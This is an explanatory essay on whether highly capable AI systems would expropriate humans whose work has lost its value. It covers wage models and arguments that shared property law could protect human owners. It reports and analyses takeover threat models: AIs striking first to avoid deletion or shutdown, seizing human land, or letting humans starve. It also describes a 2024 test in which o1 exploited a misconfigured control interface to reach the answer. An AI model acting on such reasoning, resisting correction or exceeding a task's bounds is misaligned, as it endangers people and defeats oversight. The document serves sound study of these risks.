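# How advanced AI systems would treat humans who no longer do productive work

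## The question, and what it means for humans to be economically unproductive

A post-labour economy is one in which AI systems do nearly all useful work and human labour has almost no market value. No such economy exists. Economists and writers on AI safety study the idea because most people today live by selling their work, and in a post-labour economy most people would be economically unproductive, meaning they could not earn enough from work to live on. They might still own property, such as land and shares. A rentier is someone who lives on income from property instead of work, as many retirees do, and a whole population could in principle live that way while machines did the work.

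In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, Daniel Filan and his guest Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, describe a world in which humans no longer do productive work. Filan sets it around 2100. For some decades, AI systems were better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, so the two worked side by side under the same ownership rules. Now AI systems do all the work. Humans own land and companies, including companies that make AI systems, but they don't own the systems themselves, which earn wages and hold property. An earlier proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein left AI systems with a reason to hire people, for instance to maintain data centres. Assadi doesn't rely on that reason, and the humans in his scenario can live entirely on income from what they own. The question is whether the AI systems would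 take everything the humans have, since they presumably could.

### Wages, upkeep and property

Having no comparative advantage, earning less than it costs to live, and owning nothing are separate conditions, but discussions of this future often treat them as the same. A small example shows how they differ.

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if making it costs that producer less, in other goods forgone, than it costs someone else. Suppose an AI system and a human can each make designs or meals:

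| | Designs per hour | Meals per hour | Cost of one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 50 | 2 designs |
| Human | 1 | 2 | half a design |

The AI system is far better at both jobs. But it gives up 2 designs for every meal it cooks, while the human gives up only half a design, so the human has the comparative advantage in meals. If they trade at any rate between half a design and 2 designs per meal, both do better than they would working alone. The economist David Ricardo made this point about countries two centuries ago, and it holds however large the gap in ability is. The human would lack a comparative advantage only if the AI system gave up exactly half a design per meal too, for example if it could produce 100 designs or 200 meals an hour.

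The advantage may earn the human too little to live on. No AI system will trade more than 2 designs for a meal, because it can cook the meal itself by giving up 2 designs. An hour of the human's work therefore earns at most 4 designs, which is still more than the 1 design the human could make alone. But the human needs food, warmth and shelter, which take land and energy that AI systems could also use. If that land and energy would rent for 10 designs per hour of human work, the wage falls at least 6 designs short of what the human needs to stay alive. Both parties gain from the trade, but the human still starves unless other income covers the shortfall.

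Better AI systems can widen the gap between the human's wage and upkeep without lowering the wage. If the AI system becomes ten times faster at both jobs, it still gives up 2 designs to make a meal, so the human's hour is still worth 4 designs. But a plot of land that houses such a system may now yield ten times as much, and if rents rise in proportion, the human's upkeep rises to 100. Small frictions can also make hiring the human not worthwhile. Even at the original speeds, an AI system that spends three minutes ordering and checking the human's meals gives up 5 designs, more than the hour's cooking is worth to it.

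*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, as agreeing that comparative advantage will keep humans relevant in the short term, while expecting AI to become so effective and cheap in the long run "that this will no longer apply". Strictly, the principle applies however cheap AI becomes, but the work it leaves for humans may not pay a living wage, which is probably what he meant.

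Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, worked that point out for the research group Epoch AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. He starts from a textbook production function:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A the level of technology, L labour (human and AI together), K capital and W land. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more unit of labour adds to output, which in this function equals a × Y/L. Investment can multiply labour and capital, but not land. If c = 0.1, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while technology does not change, output grows only about five hundredfold. Output per worker and the wage therefore both halve.

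Since the Industrial Revolution, technological progress has outpaced population growth and raised wages, and Barnett thinks this could continue for many years after AGI arrives. He also sees a short-run risk to wages, because firms can add computers much faster than railways and factories, so there could be too many AI workers for the existing equipment. He is pessimistic about wages in the long run because he expects physical limits to slow progress. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy push wages down again, as scarce farmland did before the Industrial Revolution. In an economy with only human workers, starvation eventually stops the fall by shrinking the workforce. With AI workers, wages can keep falling towards the cost of running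 an AI system.

Barnett guessed there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are his own judgements, not results of the equation, and they allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer a human.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses a different model and finds a similar rule for wages. As computing power expands, wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce the human's work. The meals example has the same structure, since the AI system needs 2.4 minutes to cook what the human cooks in an hour and could have made 4 designs in that time. Restrepo also finds that labour's share of national income goes to zero. Wages can hold steady while their share falls to zero, if the rest of the economy keeps growing. In his model, humans may also keep some kinds of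 work entirely to themselves, because that work is not essential to growth.

The example above assumes that the human keeps the land. Eliezer Yudkowsky questions that assumption in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI far more capable than humans. He accepts Ricardo's arithmetic but objects that it only compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both parties go on existing. It leaves out the option of taking the other party's resources. In the example, whoever seizes the human's land and energy gains 10 designs an hour, while everything the human can produce in that hour is worth 4. His historical cases are the horses that went to the glue factory once cars arrived, and the Native Americans, of whom he writes, "Their labor wasn't necessarily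 more profitable than the land they lived on."

Gains from trade are therefore not enough to protect an owner. Seizure may still leave the taker worse off, because the calculation excludes any losses from fighting or from alarming other owners.

The remaining condition is owning nothing, which low wages do not cause. In Barnett's production function, the rent on a unit of land equals c × Y/W. When labour and capital grow a thousandfold, the wage halves, but rent rises about five hundredfold. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that wages will collapse, perhaps below subsistence, while most people become vastly better off, because wages are only one source of income. They wrote it for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories and so has an interest in making full automation look attractive. Their reasoning holds for people who have investments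 or are supported by a government or charity, but only if those claims are honoured. Barnett himself writes in his earlier essay that humans might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

### Human labour in late 2026

Human labour is still far from worthless today. In November 2026, US unemployment was 4% and average private-sector pay was $38.10 an hour, up 3% in a year before adjusting for inflation (IBTimes UK, *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but they had added about 86,000 a month from January to October, some of them in building data centres (Hindustan Times, *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November*, 2026). The clearest signs of trouble are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young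 Workers*, find that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. They find no such gap for experienced workers and little change in base pay, and they do not claim to have proved that AI is the cause. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, attributes the extra unemployment in exposed occupations to people finding jobs more slowly, not to people losing them faster. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in graduate unemployment in summer 2026 and found none. Even in the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, where GDP is 32% higher by 2030, pay for cognitive work is only 11.5% below where it would be without AI.

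### What could happen to human owners

Suppose, though, that the wage does fall below upkeep and humans live on what they own. Writers on the subject have at least five outcomes in mind:

- Full protection: humans keep their property and go on drawing income from it.
- Partial expropriation: expropriation means taking an owner's property without adequate payment, by force or by law. AI systems might take the land and leave the shares, or take most of everything and leave enough to live on.
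- Lawful erosion: nobody breaks a rule, but taxes, new statutes and bad bargains move property out of human hands over the years.
- Neglect: AI systems have no designs on human property, but they use up something that humans need and never owned, such as sunlight.
- Killing, whether to get the property or to remove a nuisance.

The boundaries are not sharp. A worker who loses everything can start again, but a rentier who loses everything and cannot earn a living will die unless somebody supports her. Partial expropriation covers a very wide range of losses. If rents have risen five hundredfold, an owner who loses nine-tenths of her land still draws fifty times her old rent, though higher food prices will offset some of the gain.

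The title of Yudkowsky's essay refers to neglect. He imagines AI systems building a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so the builders would give up that fraction of their income by leaving a gap for it. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. The builders would have to give up very little to spare humanity, but that helps only if they want humanity spared.

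### Assumptions that divide the writers

Writers disagree about these outcomes largely because they make different assumptions about the AI systems, often without stating them.

One assumption concerns the number of independent AI systems. A single system that does all the work and controls all the force has no other systems to alarm and little need for property rules. Many systems with separate interests need a way to settle who controls what, and how they treat humans may then affect how they treat each other. Assadi assumes many systems, at several levels of ability. They are hard to count because software can be copied, and a thousand copies with the same aims might behave as a thousand owners or as one.

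Another is the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, lasting years or decades, humans and successive generations of AI systems would spend much of that time signing contracts with each other, saving, and using the same courts, as Filan sketches. In a fast takeoff, lasting perhaps months, one system could pull ahead of the rest before any such habits had formed.

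Writers also differ on whether AI systems will have lasting goals of their own. A system with no goals beyond its current task has no savings to protect and no reason to worry about the future. Assadi would give property rights only to systems whose goals stay consistent across situations, and does not think it makes sense to give them to a model like Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Yudkowsky expects commercial pressure to produce relentless systems. He argues that if an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count that as a failure and build another. His evidence is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. When the program that o1 had to break into failed to start, o1 found a misconfigured control interface, launched a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. The test shows persistence within one task, but it doesn't show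 whether systems will have goals that last across tasks and years.

### Coordination games and focal points

If there are many AI systems with lasting goals, the argument over human property is partly about coordination games, in which each party does best by following the same rule as the others. Driving is the usual example, because everyone in a country needs to drive on the same side of the road, but it matters little which side that is.

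When several rules would work, people need some way to converge on one. Suppose two friends agree to meet at a large railway station but forget to say where, and neither has a working phone. Both will probably go to the big clock in the main hall. The clock is no better a meeting place than platform nine, but each friend expects the other to think of it. This makes it a focal point, an option, such as a place or a rule, that parties to a coordination game settle on because each expects the others to.

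Ownership works in much the same way. Assadi points out that without ownership of his house, he would have to go door to door every evening looking for an empty one, and so would everyone else. AI systems that work and trade with one another would want to avoid a similar problem. They could do so with a rule that protects every owner's property, or with one that protects only the property of AI systems, under which humans would lose their land. Either rule would keep AI systems from fighting among themselves, so the usefulness of property is not a reason to choose one over the other. The choice would depend on which rule each system expected the others to follow, and on whether any of them had reason to fear a rule with exceptions.

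## The case for protection through shared property law

Shared property law means one set of ownership rules that covers both humans and AI systems. Several writers think it could protect humans whose work has lost its value, because AI systems would need ownership rules for their own dealings and could not easily exclude humans from those rules. The earliest statement of the idea did not explain why AI systems would follow the rules. Later writers have offered two explanations, one based on AI systems' trade with humans and the other on their dealings with each other.

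### The same law for everyone

The economist Robin Hanson set out the idea in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had asked his students what kind of robots they wanted in future, and most wanted robots that were weak, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop the same week, two dozen experts were mostly willing to accept very powerful robots, but thought it essential that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

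Hanson asks the reader to imagine having to move to another country. A sensible person would want friends there, a market for her skills, cheap goods, and protection from theft and violence. She would not look for a country full of short, stupid, sickly people, or choose one by its residents' answers to a survey about values. If she were moving to retire, the market for her skills would matter less, but her other criteria would stay the same. Hanson thinks that humans living among far more capable robots will be in the retiree's position, and should mainly want the robots to keep the peace with humans by the same law that the robots use among themselves. He expects that human savings would buy "a comfortable if not central place" in such a rich world.

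Hanson allows exceptions, saying the robots' values would matter if the robots crowded humans out of things like hiking trails, could vote to overturn the law, or were unhappy enough to revolt.

The comparison makes a stronger case for what humans should want than for whether they will get it. A retiree can choose a country with honest courts and leave if the courts go bad, but humans in a robot economy could not leave. Hanson also predicts a long and prosperous future only if the robots use one law for everybody. A commenter on the post asked why engineers who could build robots to obey the law could not give them other good values too. Another pointed out that the law would also have to stop anyone from seizing central power.

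### Contracts and repeated trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that trade would give AI systems a reason to leave humans alone. They start from present law, under which an AI system is the property of the company that made it, which may delete or retrain it at will. They then imagine systems of roughly human ability whose goals partly conflict with their owners' goals. A company would rather run a system that shares 80% of its goals than one that shares 40%, so it has a reason to shut down the second system. If that system can foresee this, it has a reason to strike first, and humans who foresee that have a reason to strike even sooner.

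The article models this as a game with two players, humans and AIs. Each player can either attack, by trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other. Each cell below lists the AIs' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by not attacking. If humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving humans alone. The AIs get more by attacking in both cases, and because the table is symmetrical, so do humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing its own choice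 alone.

The numbers are illustrative, but their order reflects the assumptions that the winner of a war can use the loser's resources, that war destroys part of what the winner could gain, and that attacking is better than being attacked. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening AI systems with punishment would not help, because they already expect deletion. Giving them only a right not to be deleted would not reliably help either. Humans could still make them spend nearly all their time on human projects. In the article's example, humans would then get 3,500 and obedient AIs 1,500, which is better for the AIs than the 1,000 they would get from a war. But this peace is fragile. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans and AIs would have 3,999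 to divide when humans exploit them. Humans would need at least 3,000, or they would do better to ignore the AIs, and the AIs would need at least 1,000, or they would do better to rebel. Those minimums add up to 4,000, which is more than there is to divide. AI systems might also doubt that humans would keep honouring a promise that costs them money.

Both sides gain from a contract. Suppose a seller values an item at 1, a buyer values it at 6, and they agree on a price of 3. If nobody enforces the deal, the buyer does best by taking the item without paying and the seller does best by taking the money without delivering, so they don't trade. If a court makes whoever cheats pay damages, they trade, and the seller ends up with 3 in money while the buyer has an item worth 3 more than its price. With contract rights, an AI system could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. The system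 would also need the right to own the computing time, since otherwise its maker could take it back. And it would need the right to sue anyone who harmed it.

No court could enforce a contract in which AIs and humans promised not to destroy each other, because a breach would probably destroy the court too. But the two sides can repeat small trades indefinitely, whereas a successful attack happens only once. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, each side has gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would do best to keep trading.

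That calculation counts a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. The article treats discounting as a minor complication that would generally require more trades, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades starting at 3 adds up to only 300. The total exceeds 5,000 only if the discount is less than 0.06% per trade. That may not be a severe limit, since with one trade a day it allows a discount of about 20% a year.

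A more serious limitation is that mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Contract rights therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which peace is the best outcome for both sides, but each does better by choosing it only if it expects the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein accept a version of this point, and they think law can serve as a focal point even if it cannot compel anyone.

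Proponents also cite evidence linking trade to peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is closer to a world in which humans live off their investments, because participants acquired a stake in the other side's economy without working with anyone there. But Israelis and Palestinians both had working economies, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat a group that produces nothing.

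### When AI systems no longer want human work

The long series of trades requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein say that AI systems might buy land or other resources from humans for a while, but that once humans had sold these, "human labor must remain valuable to AIs" or the rights would stop protecting anyone.

The peaceful result depends on there being no known last round. If humans had enough resources to sell for 500 rounds and nothing after that, peace would be worth 1,500 to the AIs and an attack would be worth 5,000, so the AIs would attack. Both sides could also see the end of trade coming, which would give each a reason to attack first.

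Rentiers could lease their land instead of selling it, and leases can continue indefinitely. But Yudkowsky's objection to Ricardo applies to leases too, because an AI system that seized the land could use it in the same way without paying rent.

Salib and Goldstein think human work may stay valuable for longer than most people expect, depending on what AI systems are short of. They imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which is better than humans at every job. If it is short of computer chips, it may still hire humans to maintain its servers, because humans don't need chips to live and the system can then use all its chips to look for primes. If it is short of energy, humans compete with it, because they need energy to live and the system could do the maintenance itself with less. It would then have a strong incentive, they write, to take the world's power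 supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

The case in which humans keep their jobs may also be the less durable one. An economy full of AI workers can build more chip factories but not more land, and the limited supply of land pushed human wages below subsistence in Barnett's model.

### Protecting owners who do no work

Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights*, a post he last edited in January 2026, does not depend on demand for human labour. He argues that humans would be protected by the AI systems' relations with each other. The two-player game cannot represent this argument because it treats all AI systems as a single player.

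Assadi argues that if AI systems took everything from humans, they would weaken the rule that protects every owner, including themselves. Each AI owner would have to consider that somebody might take its property next. Because others would share this worry, they would work and invest less, so there would be less to buy with the stolen wealth. He thinks this reasoning holds even if AI systems dislike humans, share none of their values, could defeat them easily and have no direct trade with them.

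Like Hanson, Assadi thinks that humans can live safely beside AI systems with strange goals. The standard example is a system whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. Such a system could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips. It might prefer to own the whole world and turn it into paperclips, but it would have to weigh a risky revolution against a steady income. If there are many AI systems and none can win a revolution alone, the steady income may yield more paperclips. Assadi makes an exception for systems with the desires of a serial killer, because nothing they could lawfully buy would satisfy them.

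Assadi also denies that respect for property depends on a human instinct that AI systems might lack. In many hunter-gatherer groups, a hunter has to hand over his kill to be shared. If he refuses, the others ridicule and shun him, and may eventually kill him. Large societies developed much stronger property rights because they needed them to coordinate, so AI systems in a complex economy might keep such rights for the same reason. But if property rules follow from what a group needs, a society of AI systems with different needs might end up with different rules, a worry that Assadi does not draw from this evidence.

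Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states have more than enough votes to amend the Constitution and strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Seizing Alaska's wealth would give every American outside Alaska about $3,000. Assadi thinks they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere. His evidence for what happens when that trust is lost is the collapse of the Soviet economy after the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops.

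The arithmetic supports him. American households own well over $100 trillion, so if the seizure of Alaska cut the value of everything else by 1%, they would lose more than they gained. Similarly, if humans owned 5% of the world's wealth, AI systems as a group would profit from taking it only if the seizure destroyed less than 5% of the total. Assadi expects AI systems to end up with most property anyway, because they will earn more than humans and invest the money, and this would leave them less to gain from a seizure. The example doesn't show how much damage a seizure would do, and if AI systems thought it would do almost none, even a small gain would be worth having.

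A group of AI systems that seized land might also keep all of the gain while suffering only part of the damage. On AXRP, Filan raised a related worry. Suppose each AI system has a 0.5% chance of trying to expropriate somebody, and the first attempt makes others more likely. With 200 independent systems, the chance of at least one attempt is 63%. Assadi found a possible chain reaction "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AI systems might police each other to prevent it.

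### Rival rules

AI systems could avoid the damage if they switched together to another rule that protected their own property just as well. Assadi accepts that his argument works only if changing the rule would harm AI systems more than it helped them. He considers three alternative rules: a single system owns everything, only systems with superhuman coordination can own property, or only AI systems can.

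A single system could own everything if it pulled far enough ahead of the rest. Assadi concedes that such a system would have no reason to spare human property, but he thinks one is unlikely to emerge. The usual account of how one could emerge is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software and the improved systems make further improvements faster. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient, which allows still more research, and progress accelerates. If r is one half, efficiency doubles only when effort quadruples, and progress slows down.

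The estimates of r are very noisy, and Assadi thinks there is about a 50% chance that r has been above 1 for AI in recent history. But AI companies were also adding chips and data during that time. In a sudden explosion, the supply of chips would be fixed, and AI systems would have to generate all their own data. He therefore puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 5 to 10%.

He also expects a gradual transition because the abilities of AI systems are uneven. When he wrote the post, the best models could solve mathematical olympiad problems but had trouble booking a flight. Systems like that need human partners, and would work under human law for a long time before they could manage without it. But any one gap in ability may close within months, so the argument depends on new gaps continuing to appear.

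Assadi disputes the idea that only superb coordinators would own property, because coordination is hard even for perfectly rational parties. Bargains fail when the parties have private information that they can't safely reveal, or when they can't bind themselves to keep a promise later. He doubts that AI systems could remove these problems completely by inspecting each other's software. He also points out that property can be secure despite a large gap in sophistication, such as the one between Amazon and someone who sells ice cream on a beach. And if AI systems vary widely in their ability to coordinate, they would find it hard to agree on who coordinates well enough to own property.

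Assadi sees no reason why AI systems should unite against humans, even though a rule that protected only AI systems would be easier to apply. They could instead join mixed alliances or, once humans are obsolete, form rival alliances of AI systems. He argues that people can divide the world in many ways and that most divisions don't lead to war, let alone extermination. Wars of extermination usually come from an irrational ideology, or from a threat that one side carries out to stay credible. The exception is if the law denies rights to every AI system, because then they all have a grievance against humans. Slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of all the French there after the revolution. Assadi thinks that property rights for AI systems would make the line between them and humans less important.

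This reply better explains why AI systems would not massacre humans than why they would not take humans' land. A simple rule can become a focal point without hatred, and "AI systems own things and humans don't" is a very simple rule.

On AXRP, Assadi estimated the risk of extinction, human slavery or something similar at 5 to 10% if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He was estimating on the spot, starting at "maybe 5%" and then raising the figure. Much of the risk that remains with property rights comes from the possibility that one AI system, or a tightly coordinated society of them, rapidly outgrows the rest of the economy, in which case property rights would not help. His figures leave out smaller losses, such as those of people who lose their property in wars and revolutions, which he expects to continue.

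### Who would build an AI system that keeps its wages?

Shared property law would let AI systems keep what they earn. But AI systems are expensive to make, and a company with no claim on a system's earnings has little reason to build it. On AXRP, Filan wonders whether the proposal is secretly a way to pause AI development.

Assadi's main answer is that companies would make AI systems that want to pay them back. He thinks it would be fairly easy to train a version of Claude that willingly gave its wages to Anthropic. Filan suspects that this will get harder once systems can work coherently for months at a time, though he declined to make a firm prediction. He also argues that the answer depends on companies solving alignment, which means getting an AI system to want what its makers intend. If a company can do that well enough to make the system hand over its wages, it can presumably also make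 the system leave human property alone. Humans would then need property law much less.

Assadi agrees that his proposal would have little point if alignment were guaranteed forever. He expects the first systems to be easy to align but is less sure about their successors. As some kinds of AI system spread and others die out, their values may gradually move away from those of the first systems. He wants property law to be in place before this value drift has gone far. If alignment turns out to be hard from the start, companies will not be able to count on getting their money back and will build fewer AI systems. The proposal would then act as a pause, and Assadi seems content with that.

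As a compromise, the company could receive a share of the system's income through a tax or partial ownership. Filan thinks a tax of around 10% could make sense. The two also discuss whether companies would build AI systems just for the benefits of trading with them, such as new cancer treatments. One company would pay the cost, but everyone would share the benefits. Assadi compares training costs to a signing bonus for a new employee. As he understands it, training a model costs about as much as running it over its lifetime, so the bonus would be about half of the total pay, and he doubts any employer has ever offered one that large.

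Assadi thinks the need to recover training costs would also encourage companies to work on alignment, whereas Salib and Goldstein take the level of alignment as given. Filan objects that a company with no wages to collect would still fear a rebellion, perhaps more so. Assadi replies that a rebellion would harm everybody, and the company would suffer only part of that harm. He mentions a debate in the Virginia legislature after Nat Turner's slave revolt of 1831, in which someone compared slavery to tiger farming, which may be profitable for the farm's owner but endangers the neighbours. If AI systems earned wages, a company that improved its system's alignment would collect more of those wages itself.

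But the company would profit from only one kind of good behaviour, the system's willingness to pay it. A system that always paid the company might still take a stranger's land. Companies that own their AI systems outright also have a commercial reason to make them obedient, so it is not clear how much wages would add.

### Owners who produce nothing

Suppose companies do build such systems, and humans and AI systems own property under the same law for decades before human work loses its value. Filan's main objection on AXRP applies at this point. Property rights are useful because they encourage owners to produce. A restaurant owner who keeps the profits has a reason to clean the floors, but she may not bother if she thinks someone will take the restaurant tomorrow. Humans in a post-labour economy produce nothing, so taking their land would not reduce their output.

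The objection also weakens the comparison with Alaska. Alaskans do useful work and would resist, and other Americans can easily imagine being in their position. A highly capable AI system might not be able to imagine being a human who lives on income from property.

Assadi cautiously replies that weak groups can inflict a lot of damage when they fight, even if they lose, as insurgencies show, and that humans might destroy some things that AI systems value. His case does not depend on this argument. Filan adds that richer AI systems would have more for humans to destroy, but might also be much better at guarding it.

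The objection in effect proposes another rival rule, under which the law protects only owners who still do useful work. Every AI system doing useful work would be protected, so none of them would have an immediate reason for alarm. The rule also wouldn't reduce anyone's incentive to work, since owners would have to keep working to protect their property.

A law that protects only workers could still discourage saving. An AI system that invests its wages in land or shares does so to receive an income it doesn't have to work for, so as an investor it is in the same position as a human rentier. Under such a law, the system would lose its savings when it stopped being useful, so it would have less reason to save and the economy would have less to invest. A system that expected to be useful forever could ignore this danger, but Assadi thinks that most could not, because newer systems would eventually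 make them obsolete too.

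## How a hierarchy of AI systems could protect humans

On AXRP, Assadi explained the fear of obsolescence with an imagined economy made up of humans and three tiers of AI systems, grouped by ability. Humans are the weakest group and do no useful work. Among the AI systems, A is the weakest tier, B is in the middle and C is the strongest. All three tiers have jobs, because dividing the work among them is profitable, and they own property under the same law as humans.

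Suppose the C systems proposed taking everything humans own and dividing it among the AI systems. The A systems would receive a share without giving anything up, but Assadi expects them to object because they would think they could be next.

The A systems' risk of being robbed next depends on the rule that the seizure establishes. If the rule is that the strong may rob the weak, the A systems are in immediate danger, because they will be the weakest owners left once humans have lost everything. Filan's narrower rule allows seizure only from owners who do no useful work, so an A system with a job would seem to be safe.

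### Why working systems might protect owners who don't work

Assadi answers that the job won't last. An A system that does bookkeeping might spend less than it earns for twenty years and invest the savings in shares in a power company. Somebody might then build a system that can keep the same books for less than the A system spends on electricity. The A system would have reached obsolescence, the point at which a worker can no longer earn enough to cover its costs because better systems exist. It would still own the shares, and the dividends could pay for its electricity indefinitely.

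If the AI systems robbed humans for producing nothing, they can now rob the bookkeeper for the same reason. The B and C systems can take its shares without losing any useful work, and it can't pay to keep running without the dividends. An A system that sees this coming has to weigh its share of the humans' property today against the savings it might lose later. Its choice depends mostly on how soon it expects to become obsolete and how much it will own by then.

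The B systems can expect the same fate somewhat later, and so can the C systems if someone is going to build D systems. Each tier would then have a selfish reason to protect owners who no longer work. Assadi says they should all reject "He who does not work, neither shall he eat", a rule he thinks is bad for anyone who plans to retire.

But the AI systems could protect their retirement by agreeing on a different exception, under which obsolete AI systems keep their savings and humans don't. In his essay, Assadi argues that such exceptions tend to grow, using the life of Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for the poem that begins "First they came". Niemöller at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. He had assumed that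 the persecution would stop before that point.

Niemöller's story supports the claim that such lines can move. But the speaker in the poem stays silent until his own turn comes, which suggests that those at risk may not see this in time. A line between AI systems and humans might also be harder to move than the one Niemöller relied on, because an AI system can't turn out to have human ancestors.

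On AXRP, Filan tested the argument by applying it to humans. If AI systems far more capable than humans are coming, then humans are in the position of the A systems, with animals below them. By Assadi's reasoning, humans should want to establish a norm that the strong don't kill the weak for gain, yet they still eat pigs. Assadi answered that most people have never considered how AI systems might one day treat them, whereas every AI system will know that newer ones are coming. He also pointed out that animals don't themselves follow a norm against killing. Filan thought this didn't matter, because the argument depends only on humans worrying about AI systems, whatever pigs do. His impression is that vegetarians are more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but still a minority.

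Those people have thought about future AI systems more than almost anyone, so their diets are some evidence against Assadi. But someone who gives up pork has little reason to think an AI system will treat her better for it decades later. An A system that spares humans has a better reason to expect something in return, if the courts that protect humans' shares today will also protect its own shares later.

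### Savings and retirement

The bookkeeper has something to fear only because it owns property when its work runs out. Assadi suggests, very tentatively, that AI systems might plan for this by choosing to retire, like startup founders who work extremely hard for ten years so that they can then sail around the world. Filan doubts this, because people retire when they get old and tired, and a company that builds an AI system to do work would rather it didn't look forward to stopping. Assadi agrees, though he notes that a system might work harder if it wanted to enjoy its wealth later. His argument doesn't depend on the idea, because a system that became obsolete would stop working whether or not it wanted to.

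However, a system that expected to become obsolete could spend all its money first. Whether it still had anything to lose would then depend on its goals. A paperclip maximiser would still have something to lose, because somebody could seize its paperclips and melt them down. A system that looks for prime numbers could spend its last wages on computing time, and nobody could undo its discoveries, so it would have no reason to care how others treat retired owners.

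A system could also leave its savings to a newer one with the same goals. It would then care about the safety of inheritance, but much less about the safety of owners who have stopped working.

### Upgrades

An AI system might avoid becoming obsolete by upgrading itself whenever a better design appeared. Assadi asks why humans couldn't do the same. If they could, they would have useful work again and would no longer depend on others' respect for people who live off their assets. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also suggests that people might keep up by uploading their minds onto computers and upgrading their cognition, or might do well simply by living off the wealth that AI systems create.

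Filan expects AI systems to be easier to upgrade than humans. Their makers can record the training data and inspect every artificial neuron. They could also design a system from the start to accept later improvements, which evolution did not do for the human brain. Assadi replies that an emulation, a human mind running as software, would have many of the same advantages. Filan would count an emulation as human, but it would still copy a brain that nobody designed for upgrades. He admits his argument is speculative, since developers have so far mostly improved AI systems by making them bigger and more confusing.

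Assadi thinks a large difference in cost might stop anyone from employing humans, but would not be enough to exclude them from the system of property. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people modified to do useful jobs in the far future would no longer be human. Assadi isn't persuaded, and thinks continual upgrades sound more fun than retirement.

His question about humans is a good reply if both humans and AI systems can upgrade. The worst case for humans is that only AI systems can. The A systems would then stay useful indefinitely and lose their reason to protect owners who aren't useful, while humans would remain unproductive. The A systems would still have something to fear if upgrades changed a system's goals along with its abilities, because the old system might regard that as replacement.

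### What happens if progress ends

Filan also says AI progress might eventually stop, once engineers get the most that physics allows out of every atom. The systems they had built by then would never face better ones. Neither he nor Assadi expects this to happen soon.

Assadi thinks that systems could become obsolete even then. Much of the past century's rise in productivity came from social inventions, such as better ways of managing large corporations, and the best way to run a company may keep changing as society changes. Fashions change too. When Assadi was twelve, children wore animal-shaped rubber bands called Silly Bandz, and at another time they might want slap bracelets. If different AI systems are best at making each of them, a random change in taste can make a system obsolete.

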